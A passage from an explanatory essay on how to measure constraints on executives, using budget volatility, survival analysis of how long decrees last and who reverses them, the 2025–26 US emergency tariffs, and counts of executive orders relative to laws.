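Jones and Olken found clear changes in monetary policy after leaders died, but at best ambiguous evidence of changes in fiscal policy. If erratic budgets came mainly from leaders doing as they pleased, one might expect budgets to change more under a new leader. But they tested for lasting shifts, which might not appear if a ruler who changed course every year was followed by another who did the same.

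The method can also make an unconstrained office look constrained when a ruler dies and a like-minded successor keeps the same policies. Because few leaders die in office, researchers can use the method to compare types of regime but not to assess a government now in power.

### Stalemate, shocks and blurred data

A budget can be volatile because too many people are able to block changes to it. Suppose two countries each have to cut spending by 6% after losing a source of revenue, while output grows steadily. One has a united government, which cuts 2% a year for three years. In the other, coalition partners argue for two years about whose voters should lose out, then cut the whole 6% in the third year, when lenders force them to. If spending is otherwise flat, the first country's volatility score over five years is about 1.1 and the second's is about 2.7, even though the second government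 is more constrained.

Economists call this *delayed adjustment*, and Fatás and Mihov expected it to raise some countries' scores. In their data, countries with proportional representation, where coalitions are common, did have slightly higher scores, but the difference was well within the range of chance. Steadier budgets go with more constraint on average, but one country's high score could come from a leader's whims or from a deadlock. The order of the residuals would help to tell these apart, because a deadlock tends to produce a lull followed by a jump, but a standard deviation ignores that order.

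**External shocks.** Arroyo Marioli and colleagues removed only the part of a shock that works through GDP. If a fall in the oil price cuts government revenue before it slows the economy, the resulting spending cuts count as the government's own volatility. They tried adding commodity prices to the regression, but this hardly changed the scores. They suggest that the effect of prices may be inseparable from that of GDP or too complicated for a simple rule to capture. Developing countries' scores fell over most of the three decades, then rose with the pandemic. The cost of the pandemic is a more likely explanation for the rise than a sudden collapse of constraints, although some governments gained emergency powers in 2020.

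Bad statistics can have the same effect. Fatás and Mihov noticed that government consumption in Israel jumped by seven percentage points in 1965 in the World Bank's data, but not in the International Monetary Fund's. They used the IMF's figures. Otherwise, that one year would have inflated Israel's score.

Annual spending totals miss many policy changes. A government can freeze spending in March and restore it in June, or move money from hospitals to the army, and leave the total almost unchanged. Many important decisions, including the tariffs that changed several times within weeks in 2025, barely affect public spending.

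### The search for a faster measure

Volatility is hard to use as a warning mainly because it takes a long time to measure. Fatás and Mihov required at least 25 years of data for each country, and a government that had escaped its constraints could do a lot of damage in that time.

Arroyo Marioli and colleagues also calculated the score over five-year windows, which is useful for tracking the average of many countries but much less so for a single country. If a government's true score is 3 and its residuals follow a normal distribution, then in 95 out of 100 cases a score from 40 years of data would fall between about 2.3 and 3.7, while a score from five years would fall between about 1 and 5. Even a doubling of volatility would be hard to distinguish from chance over five years, and the government might have left office before the data were available.

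Newspapers provide a much faster signal. The economists Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis built an index of economic policy uncertainty by counting the articles in leading newspapers that mention the economy, uncertainty and some aspect of policy, such as Congress or regulation. The index is available monthly and, for the United States, daily. They found that uncertainty hurts firms that depend heavily on government contracts, which suggests that the index captures something that matters to companies.

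The index measures how unsure people are about policy, and constraints on the executive can cause that uncertainty as easily as their absence can. It rose sharply in 2011, when Republicans in the House of Representatives, acting as a veto player, refused to raise the limit on government borrowing without spending cuts. It also rose sharply in 2025, when the president announced tariffs without asking Congress. The IMF likewise lists political gridlock and stalled budget talks alongside sudden policy shifts as things that can unsettle markets.

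The index can also be low when constraints are weak. If an autocrat decides alone but predictably, newspapers have little uncertainty to report, and censorship may keep them from reporting it at all. In a country with a free press, a sudden jump is a good reason to ask whether the executive has escaped a constraint, but answering that requires reading the articles to find out who caused the uncertainty.

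## Reversals: how long decisions last and who undoes them

Annual budget data miss decisions that a government reverses within the year. A researcher can catch them by following individual decisions and recording when the government made each one, whether anyone has since undone it, and if so, who.

### How long a decree lasts

Averaging the lifespans of decrees that have ended understates how long decrees last, because it leaves out those still in force, which include the longest-lived. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis, avoids this problem by looking at one year of life at a time. The researcher takes the decrees that reached a given age and calculates the share that were undone in the following year. This share, called the *hazard*, is the chance that a decree still in force at that age will end within a year.

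Suppose a president issued ten decrees and has revoked four: two after one year, one after three years and one after four years. Of the other six, three are two years old and three are four years old.

| Year of life | Decrees observed in that year | Revocations | Hazard | Chance of surviving past this year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0% | 80% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 64% |
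| 4 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 48% |

Only five decrees appear in the third year, because the three recent ones are not old enough. Those three still count in the first two years, which they survived. Statisticians call such unfinished cases *censored*. The last column is the product of the yearly chances of survival, so the chance of outlasting the fourth year is 0.8 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 48%.

Simpler calculations give different answers. Six of the ten decrees are still in force, which suggests a survival rate of 60%, but three of those six are only two years old and could still be revoked in their third or fourth year. Leaving those three out gives three in seven, or 43%, but ignores the two years they survived. The four revoked decrees lasted 2.25 years on average, which is far too low an estimate of how long a typical decree lasts.

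### What predicts a revocation

A president can revoke any earlier executive order by signing a new one. In principle, then, an order lasts only as long as presidents want it to. The political scientist Sharece Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, used survival analysis to study the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She expected an order's life to depend both on features that were fixed when a president signed it, such as its basis in law, and on the politics of each later year. Her model is of a standard type:

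*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the hazard for a baseline order that is *t* years old, each *x* describes the order or the current political situation, and each β measures how much that feature affects the hazard. Suppose *x*₁ is 1 when the current president and the president who signed the order are from opposing parties, and β₁ is 0.3. The hazard is then exp(0.3), or about 1.35, times as high as under a president of the signer's party. An order with a 2% chance of revocation this year under a president of the same party would have a 2.7% chance under one from the opposing party.

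Thrower's results supported her theory. *Persistent unilateral action* (Foster, 2024) lists the factors she found important in predicting whether an order lasted: the political costs facing the president who signed it, how well that president got on with Congress, how much the current president agreed with the signer, and how firmly the order rested on a statute. Orders signed under divided government, when the other party held at least part of Congress, were more likely to last.

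That last result matters most for measuring constraint. Thrower argues that a president who fears a hostile Congress writes a more moderate order, which later presidents have less reason to remove. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she adds that orders issued when the branches are in conflict are of higher quality and rest on wider agreement. If she is right, a long-lived decree is some evidence that whoever issued it was constrained.

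But a decision's survival may also be evidence that its maker's *successors* were constrained. *Between Two Fires*, a study of orders that presidents amended or revoked between 1955 and 2013, found that presidents altered fewer orders when they faced a hostile or united Congress or high public disapproval. These limits were strongest for the biggest changes, such as outright revocations and changes to orders far from the president's own views. Opposition from Congress or the public may therefore lead a weak president both to issue few orders and to leave an opponent's orders in place.

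Some presidents keep a predecessor's orders because they like them. In an interview with Chris Herhalt of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, Thrower said that an old order may extend a new president's authority or help his agenda. New presidents do revoke some orders with great publicity, but in modest numbers. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Donald Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017.

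### Why raw counts mislead

*Executive Action that Lasts* (Kenneth Lowande and Michael Poznansky, 2024) revisits Thrower's data and extends it to January 2021. By then, presidents had revoked about 1,600 of the roughly 6,500 executive orders issued since 1937, so about 75% had never been revoked. Most orders are therefore not revoked when a new president takes office.

Even the 1,600 revocations overstate how often presidents change policy. In 1986 Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12553, which revoked more than 360 earlier orders and accounts for about 23% of all revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described the orders as "obsolete or inactive", and Lowande and Poznansky argue that the main benefit was publicity for Reagan's campaign against red tape. Without Executive Order 12553, the share of orders revoked would be about 19%.

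The clean-up distorts lifespans as well as counts. An order from 1940 that was obsolete by 1945 would appear to have lasted 46 years, because nobody cancelled it until Reagan did. A researcher would then see orders lasting unusually long for four decades and many ending suddenly in 1986, although hardly any policy changed in either period.

Lowande and Poznansky also found errors, including 65 orders whose revocation the data credited to the wrong president. Thrower's results were broadly similar after these errors were corrected. The bigger problem was that the estimates depended heavily on which other variables the model included. For each main predictor, some reasonable-looking choice of variables could make the effect positive, negative or statistically insignificant. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the least sensitive to these choices.

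They therefore asked the simpler question of whether an order was revoked during the next presidential term. On average, 11% were. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about three points higher if the order was issued under unified government. Both results point the same way as Thrower's, so the link between a hostile Congress and durable orders is plausible, though less firm than the link between a change of party and revocation.

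Their own contribution concerns orders that are hard to undo for practical reasons. If a president sells land, releases secret documents or moves troops, revoking the order may not reverse its effects. They classified about 41% of orders as hard to undo, using keywords in the titles for most and reading the rest. In a trial, two people separately coded 200 orders and agreed on 88.5% of them. Presidents later revoked 21% of the hard-to-undo orders and 30% of the others.

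Revoking an order can also fail to undo its effects. In 2015 Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and some other military surplus from local police forces. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but by then the Defense Department had scrapped much of the equipment, and Michigan's old armoured vehicles had ended up as National Guard targets. A database of revocations would record a complete reversal, although the police never got the vehicles back.

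An order can also stay in force without being carried out. In January 2009 Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay prison closed within a year, but it stayed open. Measuring constraint by how long decisions last therefore requires checking what the government did as well as which documents were in force.

### Why some decrees outlive their makers

The "Mexico City policy" denies federal money to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion, and since 1985 American presidents have switched it on and off according to party. Obama had a policy of not enforcing federal cannabis law in states that had legalised the drug. In January 2018 Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, who opposed legalisation, withdrew the memos setting out this policy, but two years later prosecutors had not visibly resumed enforcement. Foster built a formal model to explain why the two policies fared differently.

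The model has two interest groups that want opposite things and two stages, each with a president and a Congress. In each stage, the groups spend money or effort to pull politicians towards their side. Congress can then pass a law, which the president can sign. If no law passes, the president can act alone, but can move policy only a limited distance from where it started. In the second stage, a new president and a Congress both lean the other way.

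Suppose 0 is the original cannabis policy and higher numbers mean looser enforcement. The first president wants 5 but can reach only 2 acting alone. Congress and the next president would both choose −1 if nobody lobbied them. Each point by which the pro-cannabis group outspends its opponents raises every politician's preferred policy by one.

| Group's advantage, first stage | What happens | Group's advantage, second stage | What the new president and Congress now want | Result |
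| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The president acts alone and sets policy at 2 | 0 | −1 | They undo the decree |
| 0 | The president acts alone and sets policy at 2 | 3 | 2 | The decree survives |
| 4 | Congress passes a law at 3 | 4 | 3 | The law survives |

In the first row, the group stays weak because the decree does nothing to strengthen it, as in Foster's example of the Mexico City policy. In the second row, the decree strengthens the group. Cannabis growers and shops, for example, could open, earn money and hire lobbyists, which made them harder to shut down by the time an unfriendly administration arrived. Political scientists call this *policy feedback*.

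The third row gives Foster's explanation for why laws tend to outlast decrees, which is a selection effect. A group strong enough to get a law through Congress is usually strong enough to defend it later, while a group that has to settle for a decree is often too weak to save it. Foster accepts the usual explanation, that laws are legally harder to change, may also be true, but some of the difference in lifespan could exist even if both were equally easy to repeal.

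The model is more a way to think through the problem than a test. Its players consider only the current stage, although Foster reports that the main results largely hold when they plan ahead. The cannabis case fits the model, but public opinion was also moving towards legalisation, which could have restrained Sessions without help from the industry.

If Foster is right, a decree's survival may be evidence of a limit on the successor that counts of institutions leave out, but it does not show that the first president faced any limit when he signed it. A president who can act alone long enough to create a new industry can constrain his successors by doing so.

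### Four kinds of reversal

Suppose two presidents each issue ten decrees, and two of each president's decrees end within a year. The first president revokes his two because he changes his mind, while courts strike down the second president's two. Both sets of decrees have a first-year hazard of 20%, although the first president seems to do as he likes and the second plainly can't.

| Who undoes the decision | What it suggests | What could mislead |
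| --- | --- | --- |
| Its maker, at will | Weak constraint: nobody else had to agree to the decision or to its end | The maker may have foreseen a defeat in court, or learned something new |
| A successor | Elections change policy, but decrees bind nobody for long | A decree may survive because the successor is weak, or end when it no longer matters |
| A court or legislature | A working constraint | A long run of defeats may mean that the executive keeps exceeding its powers |
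| Its maker, under pressure from markets or the public | An informal constraint that no law provides for | Leaders seldom admit to the pressure, and outsiders may see it where there was none |

Survival analysis can separate these causes by calculating a hazard for each. To calculate the hazard of defeat in court, a researcher counts only court defeats as endings and treats a decree its maker withdrew as censored on the withdrawal date. The first president then has a court hazard of zero and the second has one of 20%.

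Deciding who caused a reversal is often harder than calculating how long the decision lasted. Courts stopped Trump's first travel bans in 2017, and his administration then wrote narrower ones. Trump signed the replacements himself, but it would be a mistake to count them as changes of mind. A president may also withdraw an order the week before he expects to lose in court, and then the court has constrained him without ruling.

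A low rate of defeat in court doesn't necessarily show that the executive is restrained, either, because executive orders are hard to challenge. *Between Two Fires* explains that people often struggle to show that they have a right to sue, and that the main US statute on reviewing agency decisions does not cover presidential orders. Thrower told Herhalt that Congress seldom reverses an order directly, although it can punish a president by blocking nominations or cutting funds.

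### The emergency tariffs, change by change

The American emergency tariffs of 2025 and 2026 are a good case for sorting reversals, because they changed often and the official record is detailed. *Presidential 2025 Tariff Actions* (Hammond and Burkhart, 2026), a Congressional Research Service timeline, lists each tariff, pause and exemption up to the end of 2025. The table below shows the main occasions when someone withdrew, postponed or softened a tariff decision, and leaves out increases and extensions.

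| Date | What happened | Kind of reversal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 February 2025 | Trump postponed the tariffs on Canada and Mexico for a month, the day before they were due to start | Maker, during talks with both countries |
| 5 February | He restored duty-free entry for small parcels from China, four days after ordering its end | Maker, because officials could not yet collect the duty |
| 6 March | He exempted goods that qualified under the North American trade agreement, two days after the tariffs began | Maker at will |
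| 9 April | He suspended the higher "reciprocal" rates for most countries, the day they took effect | Maker, under pressure from the bond market |
| 11 April | He exempted some computer chips and consumer electronics | Maker at will |
| 12–14 May | He cut the "reciprocal" rate on China from 125% to 10% for 90 days | Maker, in a bargain with China |
| 4 November | He halved a separate tariff on China, which he had linked to fentanyl, to 10% | Maker, in a bargain with China |
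| 14 November | He exempted beef, coffee, fruit and other foods from the worldwide tariffs | Maker, perhaps because of grocery prices |
| 20 February 2026 | The Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 emergency law did not authorise any of the tariffs | Court |

The labels for March, for 11 April and for November's food exemptions are the least certain, because the timeline lists actions and dates but rarely motives. The two bargains with China don't fit any of the four kinds neatly. They are closest to outside pressure, since China had answered each American increase with one of its own, but a foreign government can make any leader retreat, however few constraints he faces at home.

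The parcels are an exception. Trump restored their exemption until the government had "adequate systems" to process them and collect the money, then ended it again for Chinese goods on 2 May. The delay came from a lack of capacity, meaning the staff, skill and tools a government needs to carry out its decisions, rather than from an objection by anyone with a veto.

In all eight of the president's own retreats, no one in the United States could have forced him to back down, and he could have reimposed what he withdrew. Some of his tariff increases show this more clearly. He raised the "reciprocal" rate on China from 34% to 84% on 8 April and to 125% the next day. In July he raised the rate on Canadian goods outside the trade agreement from 25% to 35%. These moves suggest that legal constraint was weak throughout 2025, even though markets, trading partners and possibly shoppers set some informal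 limits.

Five small businesses and 12 states won in the trade court and on appeal. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the law gave a president no power to impose tariffs, so redrafting the order under the same law would not have helped. Three of the six, including Chief Justice Roberts, also objected that the government's reading would let a president set tariffs without limit and change them whenever he liked. The erratic tariff record of 2025 illustrated their concern.

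Before Trump's second term, Thrower told Herhalt that sympathetic judges would make Trump's path through the courts easier, and that research strongly supports the view that judges rule less often against presidents who share their ideology. But two of the justices in the majority that voted against him, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, were his own appointees. A ruling against a president by judges he appointed is better evidence that the courts constrain him than one by his opponents' appointees.

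The ruling also applied to tariffs already collected. The government had taken in more than $166 billion under the emergency tariffs, according to the accounting firm BDO, and on 4 March the trade court ordered customs officials to refund importers through their normal procedures. In the third phase of refunds, officials cleared nearly 16 million more imports in just over two weeks, according to Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase*.

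Still, the president kept much of the policy. On the day of the ruling he proclaimed a 10% tariff on imports from all countries, which took effect four days later. He used Section 122, which no president had used before, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The trade court also upheld his ending of the small-parcel exemption, ruling that the 1977 law did allow that, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*.

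New tariffs replaced the Section 122 tariff as soon as it expired on 24 July. ABC News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries as his 10% levies* (2026) described rates of 10% to 12.5% on 60 trading partners that supply 99% of American imports. The administration imposed them under Section 301, accusing those partners of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. Richard Neal, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles trade, called the justification "too convenient to be taken seriously".

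The Court's ruling limited how far and how fast the president could change tariffs, though the minimum rate that most countries faced changed little. That rate was 10% from April 2025 until the ruling, 10% again from 24 February, and 10% to 12.5% from July. Before the ruling, the president could change the emergency tariffs overnight, and the "reciprocal" rate on China had reached 125%. Section 122 limited him to 15% for 150 days. Under Section 301, the administration had to investigate and then propose the forced-labour tariffs about a month in advance, and in that time some countries tightened their rules and won lower rates. India's rate fell from 12.5% to 10% before the tariff began.

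Lifespans alone would be a misleading measure of constraints on the president. The country-specific tariff rates of April 2025 lasted about a day in their original form. They ended because bond prices fell, and nothing in law stopped the president from bringing them back, as he did with revised rates in August. The 10% minimum lasted 321 days, until the Court ruled that he had never had the power to impose it.

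A court may also reverse the Section 301 tariffs. A spice importer and a watch importer were due to argue in the trade court on 30 September 2026 that the administration had not properly established its forced-labour cases against dozens of countries, according to News From The States' *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say* (2026). A win would show that the courts are checking the evidence behind a tariff as well as the law it cites. A loss would be harder to interpret, because judges might uphold the tariffs either because they found the evidence sound or because they decided that weighing it is the executive's job.

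## Decree use: strength, weakness or delegation?

President Trump imposed the emergency tariffs by executive order, although his party controlled both chambers of Congress. He may have expected Congress to refuse, which would make the orders a sign of weakness. He may have acted alone because nobody could stop him in time, which would make them a sign of strength. Or Congress may have been happy to leave tariffs to him, in which case the orders reflect delegation and are little evidence of who would win a dispute over that power. Decrees are easy to count, but a high count could reflect any of the three.

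### The case for each reading

**Weakness.** In the classic account, published in 1960, the political scientist Richard Neustadt argued that presidents have far less formal power than the public expects, so they succeed mainly by persuading others. On this view, a president issues commands as a last resort, after persuasion has failed. One of Neustadt's examples was Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, which the Supreme Court overturned within two months.

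Many later presidents also acted alone because they had already lost in Congress. *Anticipating unilateralism* (2020) lists several examples from recent decades. Barack Obama protected young immigrants from deportation after immigration reform failed, and he turned to regulating power-plant emissions after Congress failed to pass a cap-and-trade law. Donald Trump declared a national emergency in 2019 after Congress had repeatedly refused to give him significant money for a border wall.

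Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, argued that the ability to act alone strengthens presidents and that Neustadt's account no longer fitted the facts. The Constitution gives the president "the executive power" without defining it, and presidents use that ambiguity to expand what they can do alone. A president can change policy at once and without notice. Congress and the courts then have to respond, which may take years, and if they fail to, the policy stands.

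Congress finds it hard to reverse a president's order. It must get the same bill through committees and floor votes in both chambers, then win two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The president needs to win at only one of these stages. When Moe and Howell wrote, Congress had overridden only about 7% of vetoes. Members also have little reason to defend Congress's power for its own sake, because they judge an order mainly by what it does for their own voters.

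Moe and Howell use a simple model to show what a president gains by acting alone. Suppose the policy is the minimum hourly wage that federal contractors must pay. The median member of Congress wants $10, the president wants $15, and the member whose vote decides whether Congress can override a veto wants $12.

| Current wage | Result if only Congress can change it | Result if the president can also act alone |
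| --- | --- | --- |
| $7 | $10 | $12 |
| $13.50 | $10.50 | $12 |

If the wage starts at $7, Congress sets it at $10, and the president signs because he prefers $10 to $7. Acting alone, he can set it at $12, and Congress can't lower it because the member whose vote decides an override would uphold his veto. If the wage starts at $13.50, Congress can cut it to $10.50 over his veto, because that member likes $10.50 at least as much as $13.50. A president who can act alone limits the loss by setting the wage at $12 himself.

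The president never gets $15, though, because two-thirds of Congress would vote to undo an order that went that far. A president who issues many decrees may therefore be quite constrained in what they contain. Moe and Howell think the model still understates the president's power, because it assumes Congress acts whenever enough members want to.

The model also implies that decrees should come in bursts. Once a president has moved every policy as far as Congress will tolerate, he gains nothing from further orders until opinion in Congress changes.

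**Delegation.** Legislators often prefer that the president decide. According to Moe and Howell, this may be because they share his goals, lack his officials' expertise, fail to agree on details, or want a policy that depends on speed or secrecy. They may also want someone else to take responsibility for a divisive choice. *Anticipating unilateralism* develops that last motive, arguing that legislators may willingly give up authority to avoid attacks from voters or interest groups. If so, many members of Congress may be content when a bill fails and the president then issues a decree.

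Moe and Howell warn against treating delegation as harmless. A president who stays within a broad grant of authority still makes the important decisions, so power has shifted to the president even though nobody has broken a rule. Delegations also last a long time. In 1974 Congress let presidents impose temporary tariffs under Section 122, but no president did so until 52 years later, when hardly any of the legislators who had agreed to it were still in office.

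### Orders under a hostile legislature

Presidents should issue more decrees when the other party controls Congress if decrees are mainly a way round a hostile legislature, and fewer if decrees depend on the legislature's consent or indifference. Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019) report in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems* that most studies of American executive orders have found that presidents issue fewer.

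Barber and colleagues suspected that the answer depends on whether the legislature can retaliate, for example by cutting off money or passing a law that the executive dislikes. The federal record is a poor test of this because an opposition party almost never holds enough seats in Congress to override vetoes. They therefore studied state governors, who also issue executive orders. Six states let a simple majority of the legislature override a veto, and 14 require three-fifths, so hostile legislatures that can override vetoes are more common in the states.

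The researchers collected 24,609 orders issued by governors from 1993 to 2013 and excluded ceremonial orders, pardons and routine administration, which left 15,762. Georgia's governors issued an average of 422 orders a year, while Connecticut's issued five. Because the states differed so much, the researchers compared each state with itself over time and allowed for nationwide changes from year to year.

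Overall, divided government made no clear difference to the number of orders, because opposite effects cancelled out:

| Kind of divided government | Orders, compared with unified government |
| --- | --- |
| Legislature lacks the votes to override vetoes | 10% more |
| Legislature has the votes to override vetoes | 51% fewer |
| Parties in the legislature at a typical distance apart | No clear difference |
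| Parties in the legislature very far apart | About 21% more |

Polarisation matters because an opposition majority that lacks the votes it needs has to win over moderates from the governor's party, and there are few moderates when the parties are far apart. Governors also acted alone more often when they faced hostile legislatures that had no power to review regulations.

Bolton and Thrower (2016), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, found a similar pattern over time in the United States. Divided government brought more executive orders before the mid-1940s, when Congress had less capacity to check the president, and fewer afterwards.

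The state results don't prove cause and effect, as Barber and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody assigns governors and legislatures to states at random. The 51% estimate also rests on few cases, since only about a tenth of the state-years had a hostile legislature able to override vetoes. But the pattern appears in both the states and the federal government, and it would explain a federal result that had looked odd.

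Decrees are hard to use as a measure of constraint. A governor who faces a hostile but divided legislature issues more orders both because he can't get his bills passed and because the legislature can't punish him. His orders show that he is weak at making laws but strong enough to act without them. A governor whose opponents can override him issues few orders, but so might one whose legislature passes everything he asks for, so a simple count would not distinguish them.

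### Whether voters punish rule by decree

Voters might also deter an executive from acting alone. Reeves and Rogowski (2018), in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, found that Americans react badly when a president makes policy alone instead of through legislation. The effect was especially strong among people who supported the policy's goals.

*Respect the Process* (Chu and Williamson 2025) extended this with survey experiments in the United States and Egypt. In both countries, people gave executives lower approval for acting alone, even executives from their own party. The main reason seemed to be that they believed bypassing the legislature breaks proper democratic procedure. The effect was weaker when people knew that most of the public supported the policy the decree advanced. Surveys from dozens of other countries gave similar results.

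*Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking* reports the opposite. Its survey, which interviewed the same people more than once and used a preregistered analysis, found no evidence that people dislike unilateral action and some evidence that they like it. Respondents were more inclined to punish a president for failing to deliver the policy. The researchers say that their study improves on earlier experiments, but they doubt that voters usually know enough to hold a president to account in this way.

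If each decree makes a government less popular, the government should issue many only when it has no easier route, so frequent decrees would suggest weakness. If decrees are popular, a government may issue them for show even when the legislature is friendly. The Trump administration seems to expect credit for them, since the White House's *Trump Administration Delivers Record-Setting Results Through Executive Action* (2026) presents executive action as an achievement in itself. Because the survey evidence is divided, a researcher can't assume that decrees reduce a government's popularity.

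### Decrees that replace laws

American executive orders mostly direct federal officials, and they need a basis in the Constitution or an existing law. In some other countries, executives can use decrees in place of laws, including to set taxes. Decrees matter more there, and it is just as hard to tell whether they reflect strength, weakness or delegation.

In Argentina, Delia Ferreira Rubio and Matteo Goretti counted 336 "decrees of necessity and urgency" under President Carlos Menem between July 1989 and August 1994. Earlier constitutional presidents had issued only a few dozen in more than a century. Menem's decrees look mainly like a sign of strength. He took office during hyperinflation and had reason to hurry, but he also faced little resistance. In 1990 Congress enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine, which gave him a friendly majority, and the court then upheld a decree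 that had turned bank deposits into government bonds.

Germany in the early 1930s is harder to classify. In 1932 its parliament, the Reichstag, passed five laws while the president signed more than 60 decrees, according to *When Congress Stops Passing Laws, Someone Else Starts Making Them*, from the anonymous newsletter Déjà vu Politics (2026). The government had turned to decrees because it had no majority, which suggests weakness. But when the Reichstag voted in July 1930 to cancel a budget decree, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved it and issued another version, which suggests strength. After the election that followed, the Social Democrats came close to delegation by tolerating further decrees, though they did so under pressure, fearing that bringing down the government would help the Nazis.

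In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government had no need to avoid parliament, because his coalition held two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution. In March 2020 parliament voted 137 to 53 to let the government override laws by decree during the pandemic, with no end date. That emergency ended in June, but others followed, including one the government declared in May 2022 over the war in Ukraine and kept renewing for years. Parliament delegated these powers because the governing party controlled both institutions, so the delegation was also a sign that parliament was not a check on the government.

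A rising count of decrees would look much the same in all three countries. To interpret it, a researcher would need to know whether the legislature could have cancelled the decrees, whether it tried, and what happened if it did.

### What a count of orders leaves out

Comparisons within one country are also difficult because orders vary so much in importance. A 1942 order allowed the US Army to set up the zones from which it removed Japanese Americans, while one of Trump's orders in 2025 dealt with weak water pressure in showers. Andrew Rudalevige, who studies the presidency, writes in Good Authority, a political science site for general readers, that some orders are little more than plans to make plans, and that a president who issues ten orders is not ten times as powerful as one who issues a single order.

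Some decrees are mainly publicity. On his first day back in office, Trump signed a memorandum telling every department to deliver "emergency price relief". Two days later the White House praised him in a fact sheet for delivering it, although prices had not fallen. Such language, which has no legal effect, made up almost a quarter of the average executive order in the first six months of his second term.

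Routine paperwork also affects the counts. Until the 1970s, a president had to sign an order to keep a federal employee on past the mandatory retirement age. These orders raised the totals for earlier decades but are not evidence about presidential power.

Presidents also switch between types of directive. There are more than 20, and many can do the same job as an executive order. When critics called Obama an imperial president, he replied that he had issued fewer orders than his predecessors, but he had been using more memoranda. His protection for young immigrants was a memo from the secretary of homeland security, so counts of presidential orders omit it. In 2025 Trump did the reverse, using executive orders for what would otherwise have been memoranda or the equivalent of press releases. Counting only executive orders therefore exaggerates the difference between the two presidents.

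One fix is to give important orders more weight. PoliSciData's *Why Unilateral Executive Orders Don't Signal Full Presidential Power* describes a study that did this for 1947 to 2002 with an item-response model, a technique examiners use to give more credit for correct answers to harder test questions.

A researcher can adapt the idea to orders by treating each source that might mention an order as a question. Suppose a specialist journal mentions half of all orders and a general history of the presidency mentions one in a hundred. An order that appears in both is probably important, one that appears only in the journal is less so, and one that appears in neither hardly matters. Each order gets a score on this basis, and the shower order adds almost nothing to the total. The method depends on what journalists and historians notice, so a president who is good at attracting attention may score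 too high.

Another way to improve decree counts is to include many kinds of directives. In the Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone?* (2023), Jon Rogowski, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, said that he and Aaron Kaufman had gathered about 34,000 directives from 1946 to 2020, or about 450 a year. They judged about 20% of them to be significant, or about 90 a year.

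They found that presidents facing a hostile Congress tend to use memoranda and other less visible directives, while presidents whose party controls Congress are more likely to put important decisions in orders and proclamations. Suppose a president issues 50 orders and 40 memoranda a year while his party controls Congress, then 35 orders and 65 memoranda after it loses control. His orders have fallen by 30%, but his total directives have risen from 90 to 100. Rogowski reports roughly this pattern, in which presidents do not issue fewer directives under divided government and may even issue more.

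If he is right, the older finding that a hostile Congress makes presidents act alone less often may partly reflect which kind of document they choose. The results for governors could have the same flaw, because Barber and colleagues counted only executive orders. But a president who has to choose a less visible document is still somewhat constrained, because he has to give up the publicity. Rogowski said that earlier studies of divided government had produced mixed findings "in every possible direction", and after a quarter of a century of research, the evidence on when presidents act alone still conflicts.

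### The American orders of 2025 and 2026

From 1975 to 2024, US presidents issued an average of 46 executive orders a year. Trump signed 143 in the first 100 days of his second term and had reached 217 by 27 November 2025. *Executive (Dis)Order*, a report by the States United Democracy Center, which opposes many of the orders, counts 292 by 22 October 2026. That is more than Obama (276) or George W. Bush (291) issued in eight years.

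The report puts the pace at about 167 orders a year, but this average hides a steep slowdown:

| Period | Orders | Days | Orders per 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 days | 143 | 100 | 43 |
| From then to Thanksgiving 2025 | 74 | 211 | 11 |
| Thanksgiving 2025 to 22 October 2026 | 75 | 329 | 7 |
| Average for 1975–2024 | 46 a year | 365 | 4 |

He averaged about 21 orders every 30 days up to Thanksgiving and about seven afterwards. Even the slower pace was almost twice the historical average.

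Most of the fall in orders came after the first 100 days, long before the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, so the dates don't support the idea that something began to constrain the president in late 2025. New presidents usually begin with a burst of orders, and Trump arrived with a long list. Moe and Howell's model offers a similar explanation, since a president has less left to change by decree once he has moved most policies as far as he can.

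The slowdown in executive orders may also exaggerate the decline in Trump's unilateral action. He announced the emergency tariffs in executive orders but imposed their replacement by proclamation, so the replacement would appear in a count of all directives but not in the total of 292 executive orders.

**Decrees per law.** Another correction is to divide the number of decrees by the number of laws, which gives some idea of how a government splits its work between them. DeSilver (2026), in *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, counts 121 laws from January 2025 to mid-October 2026. With 292 orders, that is about 2.4 orders per law.

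At the normal rate of 46 orders a year, a president would issue about 81 in 21 months. Congresses between 1987 and 2009 had passed about 440 laws on average by this point, according to Déjà vu Politics. The normal ratio is therefore about 0.18 orders per law, and the ratio for Trump's second term is about 13 times as high. The number of orders was about 3.6 times the normal figure and the number of laws was down by about the same factor, so in proportional terms the president and Congress contributed about equally to the rise.

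Trump's choice to govern by decree does not fully explain the low number of laws. DeSilver reports that the previous Congress had passed even fewer by the same point, 106, when Joe Biden was president and Republicans controlled the House. A ratio of orders to laws would have risen in those years even if Biden had issued no extra orders.

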